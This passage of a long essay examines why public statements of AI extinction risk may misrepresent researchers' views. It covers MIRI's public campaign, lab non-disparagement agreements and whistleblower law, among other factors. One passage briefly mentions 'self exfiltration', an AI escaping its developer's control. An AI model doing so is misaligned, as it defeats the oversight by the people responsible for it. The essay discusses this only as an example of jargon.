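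The remedy a researcher favours may be a better predictor than p of whether they speak publicly. A ban on superintelligence needs the support of governments, so its advocates have to win over voters and politicians, as Miotti (2026) tried to do in the *Time* article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Someone who hopes for safer training methods mainly needs to persuade engineers, and can do that by writing papers or joining a lab. An advocate of a ban who puts p at 15% may well speak to the public more often than a methods researcher who puts it at 50%.

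The two explanations are hard to separate because people who trust technical solutions usually have a lower p(doom). If people speak publicly because of the remedy they prefer, public voices will still be more pessimistic than the field on average, but only because more of them want a ban. To separate the explanations, we would need to survey researchers on their p(doom), their preferred remedy and how often they speak in public, then compare people who have the same p(doom) but prefer different remedies.

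### Evidence from climate scientists

Climate change offers a comparison, since many scientists are alarmed about it and have been surveyed about what they do in public. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements* reports that 58% of the scientists in an international survey were willing to engage in climate advocacy, but only 29% had done so. For civil disobedience, 45% were willing and 10% had taken part. The survey included more than 9,000 scientists, according to *Climate futures*.

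Willingness is a poor guide to action. Half of the people willing to advocate had done so, as had fewer than a quarter of those willing to break the law. Their reasons for not acting included lack of time, fear for their credibility or job prospects, and not knowing how to begin. In the inequality, these all count against acting, and people can face them however worried they are.

Climate researchers in the same survey reported twice as many civic actions, on average, as other scientists, according to *Actions speak louder than words*. This gap is a rough measure of how much concern might matter, because climate researchers probably worry more about the climate. But they also know more about it and are more likely to know an activist, and scientists who did not know one were less likely to take part. Isolating the effect of urgency would require comparing very worried climate researchers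 with calmer ones.

*Climate futures* accidentally provides another estimate. Its researchers recruited 27 scientists for interviews through an advertisement in a survey about activism. Of these, 37% had taken direct action, compared with 10% in the larger survey. If the larger survey is representative, a scientist who had taken direct action was about five times as likely as another to be interviewed. Part of this difference was deliberate, because the researchers wanted environmentally concerned participants. But a journalist who asks for volunteers to discuss the dangers of AI may get a similarly skewed sample.

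*Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 climate scientists, found that they join public debates more readily when they see this as positive and within their control, and when their peers do it. If safety researchers are similar, those who speak publicly will cluster by workplace. An institute where everyone gives interviews could then dominate the public picture, even if another institute is equally worried but gives none. *What motivates people to defend science* observes that scientists have historically campaigned when they felt they could make a difference, which is the d in the inequality. Sherwood Rowland, for example, called for an end to the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

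They may overestimate that difference. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans short texts about protests against oil and gas drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest. Contrary to the team's predictions, this did not reduce support for drilling. Participants also found the scientist no less credible for joining the protest than for only endorsing it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* points out that the experiment included no scientist who stayed out of activism, so it can't show whether activism itself damages credibility. A single text about one scientist is also a weak test of what years of campaigning might achieve.

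These results only partly apply to AI. Most climate scientists cannot fix the climate by doing more research, but many safety researchers believe their research makes AI safer, so they have a better reason to stick to it. Many also work for the companies they would have to criticise. The climate figures suggest that concerned people might be two to five times as likely to be heard. But neither figure measures the effect of a higher p, and the true effect among safety researchers could be smaller.

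### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI changed from a research institute into a public campaign within a few years, and published its reasons. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

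In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. So MIRI's leaders were already extremely pessimistic before 2023, but until then they mostly addressed technical readers.

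In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them even more pessimistic, but that the public's response had given it new hope. An interview with Yudkowsky on the podcast Bankless and his article in *Time* were better received than the institute expected, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had started to warn of extinction, and the heads of three frontier labs had signed a statement about it. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI in 2023, the majority leader opened it by asking the guests for their p(doom).

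In terms of the inequality, MIRI's estimate of t fell while its estimate of d rose. The update describes policy work as "very unlikely to save us" but all other known plans as even less likely to succeed. An organisation can therefore choose to speak even when it thinks speaking will probably fail, provided it thinks research is even less likely to work. Its p has little effect on this choice, because a rise from 90% to 95% would have increased the value of both speaking and research by about 6%.

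One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. They expected more from influencing decision makers at the labs and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. The disagreement was about which kind of work would help, and the dissenter may have been just as worried as the others.

MIRI (2024) adopted a communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. People had advised the institute to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because many other organisations were already taking that approach, which left "a void at the candid end of the communication spectrum". Groups that want to influence a debate may thus choose approaches that others have neglected, and someone will speak for the bluntest position even if few people in the field hold it.

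The book appeared in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By December, according to MIRI (2025), its authors' interviews and appearances had drawn millions of views. MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time members, including both authors. For 2026, MIRI planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, much of it on governance. The book's publicity could have changed how the public sees AI safety without changing any researcher's mind. Someone who has heard Soares on five podcasts may feel they have heard five warnings from the field, when all five follow from one institute's decision.

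It is less clear whether the campaign has reduced the risk. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI considered it too early to judge the book's effect. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but much less coherent. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign that was to include cinemas. A LessWrong user objected in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the campaign's video never explains why superintelligence would lead to extinction. If d is as small as these critics fear, MIRI's choice may have been a mistake even if its leaders are right about p.

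### People who understate their fears

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that many worried people in AI policy hide how worried they are. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest remark anyone managed was that future AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

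If people who fear extinction talk in public about terrorism or reporting requirements, their listeners will take them for moderates, which weakens the claim that the public picture is too gloomy. Understatement could also make the pessimists who speak openly seem more isolated than they are. If ten researchers all put the risk of extinction at 60%, but only one says so while the other nine talk about bioweapons, a listener would conclude that the field has one extremist.

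Understating a fear can be a reasonable tactic if politicians are more likely to act on a mild warning. Soares and a friend disagreed about this after the veto of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry because it said so little about extinction. He admits that they each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

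Soares cites the early response to the book as evidence that frankness works. Of seven national security professionals he approached, five gave strong praise. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of those officials praised the book in private. The AI workers' silence is hard to interpret, because they may have feared for their reputations or disagreed with the book.

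The evidence for widespread understatement is mostly anecdotal. MIRI's 2024 strategy makes the same claim, that people at other organisations agree in private and soften their message in public, but Soares is MIRI's president, so this is hardly independent. Commenters disagreed about the cause. Soares suggested arguments over whether the risk is 25% or 90% make people sound uncertain even when they are sure the situation is reckless. One commenter knew of nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason, and another thought people mainly feared sounding unpalatable. Some mild statements may be sincere, like those of the commenter who put the risk at 25% and feared what a campaign to stop AI might do.

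Climate science offers a precedent. *Narratives of hope and concern?* reports that many climate scientists were extremely worried but censored themselves in public because they had been trained to be neutral.

Frank statements can also sound milder than they are. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". The estimate covered deaths and disruption from wars. Wennerberg (2026) complained in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that such warnings are buried in "paragraphs of dry qualifiers". A casual reader might easily miss Shlegeris's estimate, even though he stated it openly.

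People who understate their fears about AI can suddenly stop. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes people in September 2026 "finally" admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone. In a preference cascade, people who have hidden a belief hear others express it and feel free to do the same. Public statements then become gloomier even though nobody's opinion has changed.

### Does attention make people more pessimistic?

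In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, computer scientist Andrew Ng suggests that attention and praise led some people who began with mild statements about the dangers of AI to become more extreme over time. He adds that people feel obliged to stay consistent with their past statements, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. Ng also lists commercial motives, such as burdening competitors with regulation or impressing investors with a product's power, but he concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

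A common reply is that anyone who wanted money or fame would have chosen another career. Soares, for example, left Google in 2014 for a nonprofit and says he has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade. MIRI also says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Its 2024 strategy was to look for other spokespeople rather than invest in Yudkowsky's fame, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck.

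The reply counters the idea that people enter AI safety to get rich, but Ng's argument is about what happens to them afterwards. Someone who gave up a large salary for sincere reasons may still enjoy applause, and they can get a lot of attention. Coxon's first post about resigning drew 169 million views, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

Alarm can bring in money for an organisation, too. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised $3.4 million, well short of its $6 million target but still its largest ever. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reported further gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves. But donors gave enough in 2020 and 2021, before MIRI shifted its focus to the public, that it needed no fundraiser for six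 years, so it is hard to say whether alarm brings in more money than research.

To distinguish selection from the escalation that Ng describes, a reader needs dated estimates from before and after a person first received major publicity, as well as estimates from colleagues who stayed out of the news.

The comparison with colleagues is necessary because everyone has seen the same progress in AI. Suppose a researcher's p(doom) rose from 20% to 50% over four years of public appearances, while colleagues who also began at 20% rose to 35%. Shared causes could account for 15 points of the researcher's increase, and speaking publicly could account for at most the other 15. Even those 15 points may have come before the interviews, if the researcher accepted them because of growing worry, so the dates of the estimates matter as much as their size.

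In MIRI's case, the dates suggest selection, because the pessimism came before the mainstream attention. Yudkowsky was describing the situation as nearly hopeless in 2021, more than a year before his article in *Time*, and if Soares's account is right, he stopped saving for retirement around 2016. But both were already well known on forums about AI risk, where readers could reward alarming views long before television did.

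The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how public interest in extinction faded after the first wave of warnings, while Soares "didn't move on". That counts against the idea that he was chasing attention, but someone who felt bound by earlier statements would also have continued. A better test of consistency bias would be whether public pessimists lower their estimates after good news as often as their quieter colleagues do.

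## Allowing for what employers forbid or discourage

Safety researchers at the frontier labs see the most capable models before anyone else, but they work under the most restrictions. An academic can warn the public by writing an article, while a lab employee has to think about contracts, the press office, shares in the company and the opinions of colleagues, each of which discourages different statements.

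| Restraint | What it makes hard to say | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Anything learned at work, good or bad | Opinions based on public information |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism of the company, even if it contains no secrets | General warnings about AI |
| Media approval | Interviews the press office has not cleared | Personal posts and arguments inside the company |
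| Publication review | Research results the company would rather keep back | Results that help or don't affect the company |
| Equity at risk | Anything that might annoy whoever controls the shares | Praise and neutral comment |
| Fear of losing influence | Remarks that make a researcher look like a troublemaker | Criticism among trusted colleagues |

Read literally, confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements don't stop anyone from giving a p(doom). An employee who says "I put the risk at 30%" reveals no secret and criticises no company, but adding "and my employer's tests missed the worst problem" would do both. Contracts therefore tend to hide employees' reasons more than their estimates. Informal discouragement can hide the estimates too, because a newspaper may print one in a headline next to the employer's name.

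A confidentiality agreement covers reassuring test results as well as frightening ones, but the company can choose which to publish, and it has more reason to publish the reassuring ones. Publication review gives it the same choice over research papers. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month wait for some papers on generative AI, to protect its lead over competitors. A rule like that can delay research on how models misbehave, even though it isn't aimed at pessimists.

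### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on LessWrong. They also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret for life. Anyone who broke it became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", so a former employee who wrote a critical blog post might in principle have owed the company more than their total assets.

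Kelsey Piper, who exposed OpenAI's agreements in Vox, found that even acknowledging the non-disclosure terms violated them (extract in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Outsiders could therefore easily mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction with the company.

OpenAI pressured people to sign by threatening their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Start-up employees often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, and OpenAI equity could be worth millions of dollars. People who refused to sign risked losing it or being unable to sell it. Business Insider quotes an employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The threat did not affect one person who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, because they had no equity to lose.

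Daniel Kokotajlo left his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. According to the *New York Times*, he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, and he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. This fits the idea that pessimists will give up more money to speak, but it is only one case. Three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, were also free of the agreement because they either refused it or were never offered it.

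OpenAI changed course within days of Piper's first article in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Piper then published documents that cast doubt on his claim, including incorporation papers that Altman signed in April 2023 for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo describes hundreds of leaked documents showing how OpenAI pressured people to sign.

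On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority of past employees".

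The release left some people unsure what they could say. One former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so they could not announce the change without asking permission. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal status of OpenAI's email unclear.

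The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release when the post appeared. It proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so, since each announcement would make the others' silence more revealing. This would work only if people who were free reliably announced it, and most apparently saw no reason to. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released most people, because the half-dozen or so she had spoken to beforehand all told her later that it had released them. She wasn't surprised that few said so publicly.

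Barnes doubted that the clause had mattered much in her own case. She had signed it, but could not recall that fear of financial penalties had ever affected her decisions, and she had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Yet in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a few trusted people. She thought three other pressures were stronger:

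1. Confidentiality agreements, which forbid any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab.
2. The labs' informal powers, from being less keen to collaborate on research to making life harder for a critic's colleagues.
3. Researchers' wish to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

If Barnes is right, ending non-disparagement clauses would change the public picture only a little. The third pressure she describes would continue even if the labs cancelled all their contracts, and it also affects people at nonprofits and universities.

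### The right to warn

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some of them had taken their complaints to the *New York Times*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the *Times* report, in which the group accused OpenAI of "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet and Kokotajlo accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

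The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding equity.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let them discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

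OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The fourth goes much further because it would sometimes let employees break confidentiality, the first item on Barnes's list. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to give his name. More than seven former OpenAI employees might have signed if the clause had been all that kept hundreds of them from warning the public, so the low number is evidence that it was not silencing many people. The evidence is weak because most former employees were not safety researchers, the organisers may not have approached them,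 and confidentiality still applied.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google a year earlier shows that people can hold back without being threatened. The *New York Times* reported in May 2023 that he had left to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton replied that he had left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", not to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

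Hinton was 75 and famous, and also said that he was getting too old for technical work. He could leave much more easily than a 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage and no savings. The people who leave and speak may therefore be unusually old, rich or well known as well as unusually worried, and a correction that treats every departure as a sign of pessimism will be too large.

### A lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

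A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November the *Washington Post* reported that staff in Britain were objecting to clauses that banned them for life from criticising Google. The newspaper examined a contract and interviewed two employees for the report, which Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) summarises.

The staff had looked at their contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October and publicly criticised the company despite her own lifetime clause. She had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion.

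Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that one of them suspected Google might be unable to enforce the clause, but thought that in that case "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

A Google executive answered that the company does not apply the clause to former staff. A spokesperson said that Google had recently stopped extending the ban beyond employment in new contracts, and that employees can raise safety concerns internally. Both The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* and IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) point out that Google has not changed the old contracts.

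Staff want Google to amend those contracts too, so that they don't have to rely on a statement about how it intends to use them. Former OpenAI employees had much the same problem with their release emails in 2024. Google's concession also doesn't clearly help current employees, since both its assurance and its new contracts concern what happens after they leave. Google has not disclosed how many people have the lifetime clause.

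Some current staff had spoken out anyway. Google signed a deal in April 2026 that allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for classified work, and Fortune (2026) reported that several employees criticised it publicly. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, posted that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this". He later resigned, and wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that managers had largely ignored his warnings that Google would sign. The clause did not silence everyone, but there is no way to count how many people stayed quiet because of it.

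Both Turner and Liguori left over military uses of AI. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori with the researchers who quit that year because they feared AI might turn against humanity. She wasn't optimistic, since her resignation letter called the race to deploy AI agents a "net evil" in present conditions, but we can't infer her p(doom) from any of this. If Google released everyone from the clause, the public might hear much more about weapons and surveillance but learn nothing new about how likely researchers think extinction is.

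### Unwritten rules

Employees also learn unwritten rules about what they can say in public. Neel Nanda explained some of these in a 2025 online exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI. He was describing how he thinks large, cautious companies generally behave, not quoting a Google policy.

Nanda thinks a company lets employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if it trusts them not to say anything that would produce a damaging headline. They may hold alarming views as long as they are careful about expressing them in interviews. Someone who causes trouble will probably stop getting permission, so it makes sense to cooperate. It is hard to cause trouble even once on a podcast, because the company's communications department often requires editing rights and the hosts want to interview other employees later.

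Nanda thinks talking to the media without permission is a much bigger offence than writing a personal post that goes viral. Researchers can also use jargon to make an alarming point less quotable. "Self exfiltration" sounds duller than "escape the data center", though both mean that an AI gets out of its developer's control.

Nanda advised the audience to assume that anyone speaking to the public, especially for a big company, "will not be fully speaking their mind". He applied this to himself. He tries to say only true things and to avoid subjects where he can't say anything worthwhile, but he accepted that people who took his latest podcast interview as a full account of his views might draw the wrong conclusions.

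Given his advice, anyone collecting p(doom)s would be safer treating a figure from an approved company speaker as a rough minimum, since it may be the highest one that person felt able to give.

Soares was uncomfortable with this arrangement. He thought most listeners to alignment podcasts hear "lots of cheerful optimism" and none of the horror that a risk above 5% deserves. If a researcher believes the race to superintelligence is insane but must never mention it to keep the job and the podcast appearances, Soares would rather they resign and say why. He wanted researchers to make the point in a friendly aside before or after every technical discussion, not in a two-hour attack on the industry.

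Nanda replied that a company would be unlikely to fire anyone for such an aside. It might withdraw permission for interviews, and would perhaps fire someone who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions. He thought this was normal behaviour for a large company and weak evidence of how safely it builds AI, because the people who approve interviews are responsible for protecting its image and don't decide how to train models.

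Nanda worried more about safety researchers losing influence. If outspoken colleagues create a public relations problem, senior managers may see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He thought this had probably happened to some extent already, after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI. He therefore recommended arguing inside the company, through memos or comments in channels that everyone reads, which he thought had most of the benefits of speaking out and fewer of the risks.

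Employers can restrict internal criticism too. Liguori told Breese that when she shared news articles about Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, links containing the word "genocide" were removed from internal channels for breaking a rule against aggressive language. Even if an internal memo influences managers, it doesn't correct the public's impression of what lab researchers think.

Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said he used to agree with Nanda but now sided with Soares. He described "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, though looking back he often could not name anything concrete worth fearing. At one point he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, but he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him.

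Ngo sees fear for a company's image as herd behaviour, in which most people watch what everyone else avoids and few act on their own beliefs. People who try to gain influence quietly may then strengthen the taboo, while a few who speak honestly can weaken it. Nanda and Ngo agreed that these pressures exist but disagreed about whether researchers should give in to them. Since one of them was defending his employer's behaviour, their agreement is more convincing than a critic's complaint would be.

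They were also discussing a stronger statement than a p(doom), because Soares wanted lab employees to say governments should shut down every lab, including their own. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of people at the labs would do so. Soares agreed that it might be hard to find 50, but thought a dozen respected people at one lab would be enough to make such views easier to express. This discussion took place the year before the July 2026 employee statement.

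### What the law and company policies protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at frontier labs. A lab may not use a contract or company rule to stop them from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not punish them for reporting either one. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

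The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act, but not to journalists. A general belief that superintelligence will probably kill everyone is also unlikely to count as a specific danger.

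European Union law goes further by sometimes protecting people who go to the public. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Whistleblowers usually have to report to the authorities first and wait for a response, normally up to three months. They can go public at once if they have good reason to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that the authorities would not deal with the matter properly, or that reporting to them would lead to retaliation. A contract can't take these rights away.

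DeepMind's staff in London can't rely on EU law because Britain has left the EU. British law also protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they leave their jobs, but it doesn't protect all public criticism, as Radar Digital notes.

All three systems are better suited to a report about a particular failure than to an interview about the future. If an employee finds that a lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run, the law may protect a report to a regulator, but the public might never hear about it. A colleague who thinks the whole industry is reckless but has no such evidence gets little help from whistleblower law and must rely on the employer's own rules.

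| Lab | Criticism by former staff | Raising concerns internally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2024, promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers | Published its policy in 2024; includes an anonymous hotline |
| Anthropic | In 2024, promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause exists | Staff can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy |
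| Google DeepMind | In 2026, said it does not apply its lifetime clause to former staff; old contracts unchanged | Staff can use internal channels for safety concerns |

Anthropic's promise addresses the secrecy that made OpenAI's agreements so hard to detect, but it covers only safety concerns. OpenAI's commitment is broader because the company dropped the standard clause altogether. Google's is the weakest for existing staff. None of the three gives current employees the right to give an interview that the press office has refused, or removes the fear of losing influence.

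Barnes favoured an idea that would help outsiders more directly. A lab would designate certain public statements, such as a promise to stop development at a dangerous level of capability, and employees could anonymously add public caveats or contradictions. Critics could be heard without resigning, and readers could compare the company's account with what its staff believed. However, the comments would not show how common a view was.

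### Does silence make the public voices gloomier?

These restraints raise the average public p(doom) only if the people they silence are, on average, less worried than those who still speak. Suppose 40 lab researchers want to speak publicly, 20 of whom put the risk at 50% and 20 at 10%. If all of them speak, the average is 30%. If employers silence 15 of the worried researchers and 5 of the calm ones, the average falls to 20%. If they silence 5 of the worried and 15 of the calm, it rises to 40%.

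There are good reasons to expect employers' restraints to silence pessimists more than optimists. A non-disparagement clause doesn't affect someone who wants to praise the company, and press offices have little reason to block a reassuring interview. At most labs, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so without embarrassing the employer, while someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has to explain why they work there. If these were the only effects, lifting the restraints would make the public voices more pessimistic.

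At a company known for its warnings, the pressure could instead be against sounding optimistic. Anthropic's leaders talk openly about catastrophe. An employee there who put the risk at 0.1% might feel awkward contradicting them in public, while Hubinger can give a figure above 10% and keep his job. Restraints may therefore have different effects at different labs, and grouping all lab employees together could hide this.

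Restrictions on speech also change how people speak. A worried employee who can't speak freely may resign to do so, and then has a dramatic story as well as an opinion. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and wants to give a balanced interview is unlikely to give up a career for it. A rule that silences pessimists while they are employed can therefore make them more prominent once they resign.

In a hypothetical lab with 100 safety researchers, 10 put the risk at 70%, 40 at 25% and 50 at 10%, for a mean of 22%. If a tenth of each group speaks freely, the ten public speakers also have a mean of 22%. If the lab then bans all independent interviews, and three people at 70% and one at 25% resign to speak, the mean among these four is 59%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the lab meant the rule to prevent alarming statements.

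But the lab will also send approved speakers to conferences and podcasts. Suppose that all of them put the risk at 10%.

| Who speaks | Number of speakers | Mean p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of each group, freely | 10 | 22% |
| People who resigned | 4 | 59% |
| People who resigned and 6 approved speakers | 10 | 30% |
| People who resigned and 20 approved speakers | 24 | 18% |

The same rules can make the public voices look gloomier or calmer than the lab's researchers, depending on how many approved speakers someone hears. A regular listener to technical podcasts hears many of them and may think the labs are calmer than they are. Someone who follows only the news about resignations will probably make the opposite mistake. Both hear almost nothing from the people in the middle, at 25%, who make up 40% of this imaginary lab.

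Resignations select for distrust of an employer as well as for a high p(doom). Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leadership, and a colleague who also put the risk at 70% but trusted the leadership might have stayed. Nanda is worried too, but he works at Google DeepMind because he believes he makes the company safer. People who resign in order to speak therefore probably think less of their employer than the average pessimist who stays. Readers could learn from them that some insiders distrust a lab, but they could still overestimate how many other insiders do.

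Also, not everyone who leaves a company does so because of it. Some people move to a competitor, start a business or retire, and others leave to do safety research elsewhere without giving interviews. To find out how unusual the people who speak publicly are, we would need to count everyone who left a safety team over a given period, ask them anonymously for their p(doom), and compare those who spoke with those who didn't. We can't answer this question from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alone, however many people read about it.

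Someone outside the companies would need to run a similar survey of current staff, asking for each person's p(doom), what they would say publicly if nothing stood in the way, and which restraint matters most. If the people who hold back because of their employer have higher estimates than those who speak, the public voices understate the labs' pessimism. Nobody has yet collected the evidence to support a confident correction in one direction, so a correction should allow for both possibilities, for example by letting a lab pessimist be anywhere from half to twice as free to speak as a calmer colleague.

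## Allowing for what the media choose and repeat

A researcher who is willing and free to speak still needs others to pass the message on. A journalist or producer picks a source, an editor picks the quotation and headline, readers decide whether to share the story, and other journalists decide whether to call the same person again. Alarm could help at every step. It appeals to producers and makes strong headlines, frightened readers may share the story, and a guest who drew an audience is likely to be asked back. But companies also want coverage, and they have press offices, product launches and famous executives to help them get it.

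No study seems to have compared the p(doom) of the experts journalists quote with that of the colleagues they leave out, so the evidence on all of these steps is indirect.

### Who gets quoted

Journalists who write about AI rely heavily on sources from the technology industry. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a similar pattern at six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of their articles on AI were about new products, announcements and initiatives, and a third relied on industry sources, mostly chief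 executives and other senior managers.

Companies make it easy for journalists to cover them. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* reports that one British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. The paper also counted how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 16% with company ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Companies also like to hire academics who are already famous, so these figures don't prove that a job at Google gets people into the news.

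People from industry can be pessimistic about extinction. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. In the Axios explainer, Musk and Amodei both give a p(doom) well above the median among AI researchers. But journalists writing about a new chatbot or a lawsuit have little reason to mention either estimate, so an executive can be more worried than most AI researchers and still receive a year of cheerful business coverage.

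Many editors also want a critic in each story, and who counts as a critic depends on the subject. The critic in an article about a product launch may be a safety researcher who thinks the product is dangerous, but in an article about extinction it is more likely to be an optimist like Yann LeCun. Barakat found that the *New York Times* typically presented experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians.

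Adding a calm critic to a story about extinction does not make it representative. Suppose a producer invites one guest who puts the risk at 90% and another who puts it at 1%. Their mean is about 45%. The means in the two large groups surveyed were lower, at 34% among the safety leaders at the 2026 summit and 16% among AI researchers in 2023. The debate would also leave out the middle of the range, where most of the safety leaders' answers lay.

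### How often extinction is the story

Some critics think extinction crowded everything else out of the coverage of AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* notes that *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reports that many AI researchers and ethicists were frustrated by "the doomsday talk dominating debates about AI".

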